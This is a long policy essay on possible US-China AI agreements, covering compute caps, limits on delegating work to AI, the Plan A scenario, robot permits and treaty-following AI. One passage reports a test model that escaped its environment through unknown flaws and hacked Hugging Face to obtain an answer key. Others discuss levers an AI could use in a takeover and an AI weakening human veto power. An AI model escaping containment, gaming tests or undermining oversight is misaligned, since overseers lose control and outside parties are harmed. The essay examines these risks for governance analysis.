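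Trump has resisted anything stronger. He argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and on the morning of the September summit he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China's position was the same.

China's public position is different, at least in tone. Xi says AI must always remain under human control. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China still wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Chinese officials also suspect that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for both slower AI development and continued chip controls in one essay, the foreign ministry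 complained of "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The next round was due in November, around a summit in Shenzhen. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

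Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first wording would cover every shot a drone takes, but the second would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and leave 10,000 drones to choose their own targets until evening.

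China may not understand the agreement the same way. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but no promise about military decisions. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government seems to have published a joint text or the results of the planned exchange on testing.

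The two governments are discussing an integration agreement but not a compute agreement. The integration agreement takes the form of an unwritten and unverified promise about armed forces. If the promise means what Bessent says, it goes further than the nuclear statement that Xi and President Joe Biden made in 2024. Both governments could still present "minimum guardrails" as a first step toward a compute agreement.

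### Bargaining over a compute agreement

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The most obvious target is China's access to advanced chips.

In the repeated game, such a threat could get China to sign a deal, but decent terms would do more to make the deal last. Suppose a deal that froze China in second place were worth 1.5 points a year to China, and no deal were worth 2. China would refuse. If throttling cut the value of no deal to 1, China should sign, but it would have little to lose by cheating. With δ at 0.9, inspectors would have to catch the cheating within 1.7 years. If the same threat came with terms worth 3 points to China, inspectors would have more than ten years to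 catch it.

The United States has already used much of this pressure without asking for a deal. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened its chip controls again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to 虎嗅网, the American trade representative had said in September that the controls were not up for negotiation. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to sign. Their effect may also be shrinking. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under license because it was building up its own production, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

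Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, suggests in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs of a catastrophe that neither wants, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. The signs could include AI doing much more of the research on new AI, models manipulating their own tests, or a sudden jump in the use of compute. The agreement would leave open how the two countries rank against each other. Cheating would only have to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to make honesty the better choice.

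Such brakes would stop whoever reached the warning signs first, which for now would probably be an American company. China could keep catching up until it reached the same point, so it would have less reason to fear permanent second place. For the same reason, an American president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" would find the proposal hard to accept. Most of the signs would also first appear inside companies, where a rival's inspectors are least welcome. Of these signs, inspectors would have the best chance of detecting a large jump in compute from outside.

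## What each agreement would do about the other danger

The United States and China could reach an integration agreement for their armed forces but no compute agreement. The risk to people would then depend on whether limits meant for one danger also help with the other.

### What a halt would stop

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to prevent a takeover, but they expect a halt to also help against mass unemployment, and they hope for support from people who don't worry about takeover. They think world leaders would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power even if researchers quickly solved *alignment* (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend). Governments could require progress on both problems before ending the halt.

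*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption. A halt would also end that improvement. A chatbot can't lift a patient or patrol a street, so if development stopped for good now, states would still need nurses and police officers. A permanent halt would therefore probably prevent absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer look after themselves.

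A compute agreement would do much less for people who read files and decide cases for a living, because existing models can already do a lot of that work and would stay in use.

### How far existing models could spread

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share at about 18 percent in late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI in any part of the business. If the share rose seven points a year, the remaining three-quarters of businesses would take almost 11 years to start using AI. Large companies are ahead, with 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees using AI in the October data, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

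Most use is also shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. By their broader measure, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent on average, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. These forecasts of small changes may prove right, but with use this light, companies could hand over much more work without waiting for a new model.

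Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that even if AI progress stopped completely, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the internet, because companies have barely begun to build software and businesses around existing models. The comparison is partly reassuring, since the internet put many shops and newspapers out of business but states still needed their citizens. However, AI could do government work that the internet couldn't, such as deciding pension claims.

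A limit on training hardly affects this kind of use, because running a model takes so little compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the imaginary pension ministry uses a model with 70 billion parameters, and reading a file and working through the rules takes 100,000 tokens. Each claim then needs 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. To match the 128,000 claims a day that its 4,000 officials can decide carefully, the ministry would need 42 H100s running day and night at half their capacity, which would have cost about $1.3 million in 2025. If the chips ran a tenth as efficiently, it would need a little over 400. Under the draft, the ministry could run the 42 chips at a declared site, or split them into three clusters of 14 that it wouldn't have to declare.

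Governments could also try to control inference, but Scher and colleagues say that this would require more invasive measures. These controls would be hard to limit to particular uses, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is being used to decide a pension claim or to explain the decision to the pensioner. An inspector would have to read the text to tell the difference, and it would be much easier to visit the ministry and ask who decides the claims.

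A halt might even speed up delegation. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have chips to spare, so running existing models would become cheaper. In his interview, Kokotajlo suggests an early step of making AI companies use, for example, 80 percent of their compute for serving customers and only 20 percent for research. He also told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better for the world if the companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. That order makes sense if the main fear is AI that rapidly improves itself, but it would bring gradual disempowerment closer. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's scenario of a successful slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

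### Control of the chips and control of citizens

A compute agreement would also give governments new powers. Under the draft, the state would know where every large cluster is and could shut it down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work on site alongside laboratory staff and question them about what they do. A government that wanted to keep useful AI from its opponents, as Duvenaud fears, would already have most of the tools to do so.

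The draft would still let a trade union or a newspaper have its own AI without asking anyone's permission. A cluster of 16 H100s running the same 70-billion-parameter model could produce about 57,000 tokens a second. That is enough to serve several thousand people at once if each read ten tokens a second, or several hundred if the chips ran much less efficiently.

This room would shrink if governments lowered the 16-chip limit, which Barnett considers an option, and it might vanish if they controlled inference. If a state used the chips to check how much work people had delegated to AI, it would learn what everyone uses AI for, and that can itself reduce citizens' influence. An integration agreement can avoid most of this monitoring because its inspectors would check ministries and employers and could leave private users alone.

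Scher and colleagues weigh these powers against a superintelligence built by a private company, which they expect perhaps one to ten people would control. They add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance. They want any new powers to be narrowly defined, used openly, and controlled by several countries.

That comparison leaves out a government that builds nothing beyond today's models but uses them to watch its citizens. The draft would allow this. Control by several countries wouldn't help much either, because inspectors would look for large training runs and forbidden research, and the agreement would give them no grounds to object to domestic surveillance.

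### What limits on delegation would do about a takeover

An AI system that tried to seize control would need ways to act on the world, and it would already have more of them if people had delegated more work to AI.

| Lever | If AI does the work | If people do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The system can give the orders | It must deceive officers or break into their networks |
| Money | It can redirect company accounts | It must earn or steal money, and someone may notice |
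| Factories and laboratories | It can change what they make | It must persuade or hire people |
| Electricity and payments | Switching the AI off may stop them too | Staff can keep them running without it |

Weapons are the clearest case. An agreement that kept soldiers and human commanders would make a coup harder, whether the AI acted for itself or for a small group of people. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that once superintelligent systems command an army of robots, they could win a civil war or carry out a coup, because the police and the military would no longer hold the real power. He thinks AI is still very far from this but could get there within a couple of years on the present course.

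Electricity and payments may matter just as much. A government that discovered a dangerous system could shut down data centers quickly only if hospitals and banks could operate without those centers for a while. If the pension ministry had dismissed 3,680 officials, its minister would have a strong reason to oppose the shutdown, and the system would gain time.

Limits on delegation would also leave less money for frontier training. Kokotajlo estimates that a company able to automate the whole economy could earn about $40 trillion a year. Investors would fund fewer data centers if they expected the law to close much of that market, though a military project wouldn't depend on commercial revenue.

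None of this would stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system, and such a system may not need anyone to hand it control. The interview describes OpenAI testing its most advanced model on a very hard hacking exercise. The model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of the closed test environment, reach the internet and hack into Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently to find the answer key. Hugging Face eventually detected the attack and notified OpenAI.

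No bank, ministry or army had delegated anything to this model, so an ordinary integration agreement would not have applied to it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, mentions several recent cases of internal models that escaped containment and hacked outsiders. It argues that keeping AI under control requires time more than it requires chips, energy or money. An integration agreement could provide that time only if it treated AI research as one of the jobs that people must keep.

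The model that attacked Hugging Face seems to have done so only to get a good test score. A system with larger aims and much greater ability might persuade or pay people to do what it couldn't do itself. Human staff are therefore better protection against moderately capable systems than against a superintelligence.

### Whether there are really two dangers

Some researchers doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If he is right, alignment and safeguards against coups might be enough, without an agreement on AI's role in economies and states.

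Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems own nothing, humans will still own the companies and machines, and all the income will go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed, because they would be buying them.

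Davidson doesn't see why the few dozen people who lead the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers warning them. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects people to deal with gradual problems as they appear, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI that makes them better than people do.

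A related argument concerns *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Some alignment researchers see it as an extension of its user, much as an excavator extends what a builder can do. On this view, if everyone had corrigible AI, everyone would become more powerful, and there would be no disempowerment to prevent.

Davidson makes a strong case that some people would keep their power. But he agrees that most might lose theirs, and he finds a gradual loss of power much more convincing when it doesn't include everyone. In that version, owners and officials leave competition unchecked, and everyone else loses influence. Safeguards against coups can't prevent this, because nobody carries out a coup. Alignment wouldn't prevent it either. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, a fully aligned system pursues the goals of whoever controls it, even if those goals are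 thoughtless or malicious.

Competition can also push people to hand over power to AI that obeys them perfectly. Suppose the manager of a shipping company approves 50 of its AI's decisions a day, while a rival lets its AI make 5,000 and reads a monthly summary. The first manager's AI follows every instruction, including the instruction to wait for approval, and the company loses its customers. The manager can take back control at any time, but loses business by doing so. Davidson replies, in effect, that an owner could let the AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. The owner would keep the profits, but someone who can't intervene without going bankrupt has little say over what the company does.

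*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports this reply with a mathematical model. Competition between AI systems can raise the price of whatever people still supply, but it can't make AI systems need it. Once AI no longer depends on people, the value of people's cooperation falls to zero, however many systems compete. Even systems that care about people may give them too little, because each would prefer that another system provide for them.

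*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single well-meaning system could produce the same result without any competition. People who can veto a system's decisions can block its plans, including plans for their own good. It may therefore be rational for a system that aims at their welfare to weaken their ability to use the veto, leaving them with authority in name only. A corrigible system presumably wouldn't do this, but research on how to build one is still mostly conceptual.

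Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs, and AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and those who insist on the truth gradually lose ground.

He still expects leaders to avoid the worst outcomes, because only a few of them have to agree and they will deal with each other repeatedly. That may be true, but leaders who agreed on how much to hand over to AI would have made an integration agreement. His argument then shows that such an agreement would be easy to reach, not that it is unnecessary. It is also unclear whether better advisers make bargaining easier. They might find compromises that people miss, or help each side make threats it can't take back.

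### Public support for a slowdown

Voters can support a limit on AI without deciding whether the dangers are separate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported almost the same overall share, 63 percent, in February.

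*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both shares are 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults hold both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 44 percent both want the government to protect workers and think AI is developing too fast.

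Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expect it to add any, according to a Gallup and Bentley University poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* finds that worry about job losses is rising.

People can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a treaty, which would have drawbacks. Lichtenberg compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers, so a halt could put builders out of work before it saved any clerical jobs. On the other hand, Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults consider competition with China highly important. That competition is the usual argument against a slowdown, and it may persuade voters less than it persuades President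 Trump.

The coalition could also split over what a slowdown is supposed to achieve. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI is losing jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. Theusch might well vote for a slowdown, but the exception for self-driving cars in the draft by Scher and colleagues would presumably cover trucks too. Unless governments also limited how fast trucking companies could automate, he could still lose his job.

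## Proposals for a single regime

Governments could try to deal with both dangers in one agreement. The most detailed attempt to imagine this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American government makes good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments carried out the plan, he would still expect about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

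### A slowdown with open research

The two countries first declare their chips to each other, and all new training stops while they set up monitoring. Training then resumes at inspected sites under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. The scenario expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario. That looks optimistic, since about 5 percent of the world's frontier chips have no traceable owner by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The scenario calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to become dangerous, but a project with three times as many chips would presumably need less time.

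AI companies would have to publish their algorithms and a record of what happens in their training data centers. Outsiders could then check whether a company or a president had given a model secret loyalties, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep secret. The finished weights would stay closed. The main reasons, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, are that a secret project could use open weights and that anyone who had them could remove the model's safeguards.

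Each country would regulate its own companies and bargain with the others over practices it considered dangerous. In the scenario, governments ban a training practice once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that such a "deal" only lets powerful states use force with better information. The fixed FLOP limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are cruder, but a government would know in advance what it was giving up.

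In the mid-2030s, AI development would stop at systems that match the best human experts in nearly every profession but don't surpass them. Vast numbers of copies of these systems would then work on alignment. If they hadn't solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

### Compute that a rival can destroy

Companies keep building data centers during the slowdown, which creates a new danger if the deal collapses. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much faster a race to superintelligence would then be. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's improvement of itself about five times as fast, so growth by a factor of G speeds it up by

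5^(log₁₀ G)

This is 25 for a 100-fold increase and 625 for a 10,000-fold increase. A process that took a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

One proposal is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival country. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the compute they had built since it began.

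Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from starting a nuclear war, but here it would deter them from punishing a cheater. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centers, China would lose its own. Under the shares planned for 2040, China's compute would fall from 57 percent of the American total to 10 percent. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which Davidson writes would in practice mean destroying most of the physical economy.

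He suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb a country's data centers without human approval if that country cheats. This would make the threat more credible, but it would delegate one of the most dangerous military decisions to AI. A false alarm could wreck two economies, and no human would be in a position to question it, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

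The politics look difficult too. In Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if they are put there because Canada is an easy target. Mowshowitz thinks voters might accept them if Canada were paid enough.

### Permits for robots and chips

Plan A would also limit the economy, which makes it partly an integration agreement. By the early 2030s, AI and robots produce such rapid growth that governments start to fear each other's factories. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. If they started at the same size, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years:

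(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all of them can inspect. They also cap the production of robots and chips, and require companies to have a permit for each one. Companies can trade these permits, as European power stations trade permits to emit carbon. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says this system is not one of the plan's core principles.

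In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a robot permit costs around $200,000. Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", according to a passage quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. The dividend starts at $45,000 a person that year.

These figures are roughly consistent. Production may grow at most fourfold a year. If the total number of robots also grew fourfold in 2032, 60 million of the 80 million would be new, and their permits would bring in $12 trillion. A $45,000 dividend for each of 270 million adults would cost about the same, roughly 40 percent of what the American economy produces today.

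The number of chips is harder to believe. At 2025 efficiency, 5 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 5 terawatts, well above the combined average output of the world's power stations. Newer chips will need less power for the same work, but the United States would still have to build power stations extraordinarily fast.

Accounts of the plan also differ. Kokotajlo describes compute as roughly doubling each year, rather than increasing fourfold. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a supplement that Davidson quotes has the stock of compute growing about fivefold a year until 2033 and at most twofold from 2034. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, while Webull reports $1 million by 2035. Even $1 million for each adult would total $270 trillion, more than twice the world's current annual output. These figures illustrate very fast growth and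 are not suitable for budget planning.

Whatever the exact figures, the cap is too loose to save many jobs. A robot that works day and night works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time workers. If robots worked as fast as people, 80 million of them could fill about 340 million posts, twice the American labor force. The permit price wouldn't stop employers either. For a robot that lasts five years, a $200,000 permit comes to less than $10,000 a year for each post it fills, which is little for a hospital that pays a nurse $60,000.

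### Whether people would keep their influence

In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live mainly on a state payment funded by companies that own robots and chips. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence.

Kokotajlo knows the argument, and told 80,000 Hours that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". But in his August interview with Lawfare, he ranked jobs fourth among the five problems the plan addresses, behind loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war.

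The plan includes several safeguards. The dividend is meant to spread economic power as well as income. Voters would have honest AI advisers that could warn them when they were losing influence. Countries could agree to make AI refuse to work on political advertising, or not to train it to be extremely persuasive. Under the plan, research is open and dozens of companies have similar models, so no single company or president could easily control what everyone hears. Kokotajlo told an interviewer, however, that he doesn't think transparency is enough to stop a president who wants to become a dictator.

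These measures would help people understand what was happening but give them little power to stop it. An honest adviser can tell voters that parliament has become a formality, but if the police and the civil service are automated, voters depend on someone in power being willing to listen.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Voters were angry, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger payments. Legislators then refused to pay the full amount he had promised. So a dividend can be politically powerful without being secure, even in a state where most adults have other income and the government needs them to work.

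Governments could make the payment harder to take away by giving the permits themselves to citizens. In 2032, each of the 270 million adults would receive 0.22 of a new robot permit, worth about $44,000, and could sell it to a company. The income would be almost the same as the dividend, but citizens who objected to how companies used robots could refuse to sell, a little like workers going on strike. Refusing would work only as long as the government enforced their property rights, and a few million people holding out might just raise the price for everyone else.

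People outside the United States would be in a weaker position. *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* gives them a smaller dividend, according to a comment on it, only because equal payments seemed implausible. A Filipino who lost a job to an American AI company would depend on a foreign government and have no vote in its elections.

The plan ends with a delegation of power to AI far larger than any it limits. Once its fictional governments are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make policy, but the AI would refuse to help if one of them attempted a coup or ordered an unjustified nuclear strike. This would restore the check provided today by soldiers who can disobey such orders. It would also break the promise that the United States and China made in 2024 to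 keep people in control of nuclear launches. If the AI turned out not to be aligned, nobody could take the weapons back.

A complete halt (Plan S) would avoid most of this upheaval, which Kokotajlo calls a genuine point in its favor. The authors prefer Plan A because they think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Someone who worries more about disempowerment than takeover might choose differently. Davidson proposes, for another reason, stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. This could also help here, since fewer chips mean fewer AI workers.

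### Dividing up the robots

The robot cap would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because countries have no agreed starting point for dividing the permits and each obvious rule favors some countries over others. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 2 million industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 400,000 in American ones. The table shows how different rules would divide 100 million permits between the two countries.

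| Permits divided by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in 2024 | 17 million | 83 million |
| Population | 19 million | 81 million |
| Size of the economy in 2024 | 61 million | 39 million |
| Equal shares | 50 million | 50 million |

The United States would hardly accept either of the first two rules, and China would have little reason to accept the third.

Negotiators would also have to define a robot. A humanoid machine in a warehouse clearly counts, but a self-driving truck might not, and whether the cap protected Ron Theusch's job in Minnesota would depend on that definition. A factory with one computer and 40 mechanical arms could need one permit or 40. With permits at $200,000 each, manufacturers would quickly build machines with eight arms to reduce the number of permits they needed.

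Some critics of Plan A would therefore negotiate the cap separately, a year or two after the main deal. Early on there are too few robots to rebuild destroyed chip factories quickly, so the main deal could work without a cap. But the delay could hurt workers, because a cap that begins in 2032 may come after the first big wave of job losses. By then, American voters might also have demanded a limit that China didn't want to match. The cap could also divide American parties, with one wanting strict limits to protect jobs and the other wanting loose ones to create wealth.

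### Metering inference

Plan A opens up research but keeps customers' use of AI private. Inspectors could therefore see how a company trained its model but not that a ministry had given the model the work of 4,000 people. *Metered inference* could provide some of the missing information without revealing what anyone writes. Data centers would record how much compute each type of customer used to run models.

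The same inference meters could serve both kinds of agreement. Under a compute agreement, inspectors could use the readings to check the compute accounts independently. If an owner declared much more inference than the meters showed, the difference might be a hidden training run. Under an integration agreement, governments would add up the readings by industry or ministry and track how fast they rose. They could also sell permits for inference, or tax it, and raise the price if AI replaced people too fast.

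The difficulty is turning compute into jobs. If N is the number of H100-equivalents, h is the number needed to do one person's work and e is the improvement in efficiency since the cap was set, then

number of workers AI can replace = e × N / h

Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs ten H100-equivalents to do one worker's job. The American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents would then allow AI to do the work of 500 million people. If better methods made models three times as efficient, the same chips could do the work of 1.5 billion people, and governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds to return to 500 million.

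The number of chips per worker also varies widely between jobs. The imaginary pension ministry needed about a hundredth of an H100 per official, roughly a thousandth of the assumed amount. A cap low enough to protect routine office jobs might therefore leave too little compute for medical research.

A compute cap also limits how much work AI does, but not which jobs it does. Under a strict cap, permits would go to the highest bidders. A government determined to automate its police could outbid a translation agency, and it would need so few chips that the cap would barely constrain it. Protecting the roles of judges, soldiers and pension officials would still require a list of decisions reserved for people and some way to check that people made them.

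The meters would not count the use of small models that run on phones or in clusters too small to declare. A government could also abuse the meters by asking for readings by customer name, which would show it which newspaper or union had started using much more AI. Reporting only totals for large groups of customers would reduce that risk.

### One convention with several protocols

A *framework convention* lets governments negotiate in stages. They first agree on common aims, definitions and institutions, then set binding limits in separate protocols, which countries can join at different times.

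The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the best precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required countries to cooperate on research but set no targets for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut their use of the main ones by half. It took effect once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members can vote to tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the result binds all of them, so they don't need a new treaty each time the science changes.

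An AI convention could copy these features. A compute protocol might take effect only when countries with 90 percent of the world's AI chips had joined, while a protocol on human judges could start with five willing states. Members could vote each year to lower the compute cap to keep up with algorithmic progress. A single inspectorate could count chips for one protocol and read inference meters for another. The protocols could also share one definition of a human decision, so that each group of negotiators wouldn't invent its own.

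The ozone talks had two advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes they could sell. Very few factories make AI chips, so AI talks would share the first advantage. But nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that gives a country the same military and economic benefits.

The same design has had disappointing results in the climate talks. Countries adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, which set no limits for large developing countries, and global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. Governments could similarly sign an AI convention and meet for years while their companies kept automating. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which countries discuss autonomous weapons, partly guards against this by requiring each new member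 to accept at least two protocols, though states can choose the two that restrict them least.

### AI agents that obey treaties

Software is hard to verify under both kinds of agreement, so another approach is to build the rules into the AI. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would break a treaty the agents are designed to follow. Such an agent would check each planned action against the treaty's text and any agreed interpretations, and refuse any action that seemed forbidden.

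A drone built this way wouldn't fire until an operator had confirmed the target. The pension ministry's system wouldn't send a refusal until an official had spent 15 minutes on the file. The idea could also help enforce bans on research, the part of compute agreements that inspectors are least able to check. If AI systems do most AI research by the time an agreement begins, as Scher expects, a government would need to find systems that would help with forbidden research.

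Treaty-following AI depends on nobody changing the systems. A state that can train a frontier model can probably train it to stop following a treaty. It is therefore more useful against companies, local officials and careless commanders than against a government that has decided to cheat. Models with published weights are an even bigger problem, since anyone can modify them.

An honest system could also make mistakes or be deceived. If it judged 99.9 percent of the ministry's 128,000 daily claims correctly, it would still get 128 wrong every day. A commander could tell a drone that someone had reviewed the target when nobody had. Treaties are also often deliberately vague so that rivals can sign the same text, but an agent that has to act within a second can't wait for diplomats to settle what "appropriate human control" means. If each country trained its agents to apply its own interpretation,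 the agents might act on the same disagreement the treaty left unresolved.

This also risks making governments more willing to delegate to AI. A minister could argue that an AI that never breaks the rules is safer than an official who sometimes does. The system would prevent certain abuses, but people would still lose the posts that gave them influence unless the treaty required the AI to leave those posts to them.

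### Linking the issues

The main argument for negotiating about compute and integration together is that countries could trade concessions. A compute cap would cost the United States part of its lead in AI, while a robot cap would cost China part of its lead in manufacturing. With made-up values, the bargain might look like this:

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap alone | −1 | +3 |
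| Robot cap alone | +3 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

The United States would reject the first agreement and China the second, but both would gain from the package.

Linking the two agreements could also discourage cheating. In the earlier model, where each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, inspectors had to catch a state that gained 10 points a year by cheating on a compute agreement within 1.3 years to deter it. Suppose an integration agreement gave each side another 2 points a year, and both agreements ended when inspectors discovered cheating on either. Inspectors would then have about 3.4 years, because the cheater would have more to lose.

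The same link would let the failure of one agreement end the other. A dispute over whether a truck counts as a robot under one agreement, for example, could end chip inspections under the other. If each agreement had a 70 percent chance of lasting ten years and they failed independently, the chance that at least one lasted would be 91 percent. If the failure of either ended both, that chance would fall to 49 percent.

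Large packages also take years to negotiate. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which linked farming, textiles and patents, lasted from 1986 to 1994 and created the World Trade Organization. Countries began the next round in 2001 on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was, and never completed it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after eight years of talks developers could match today's models with less than a six-thousandth of the compute.

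When negotiations over a package of measures fail, negotiating the measures separately can save some of them. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep nuclear cuts only if the United States also restricted its missile defense program, and the summit failed. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty banning them in December.

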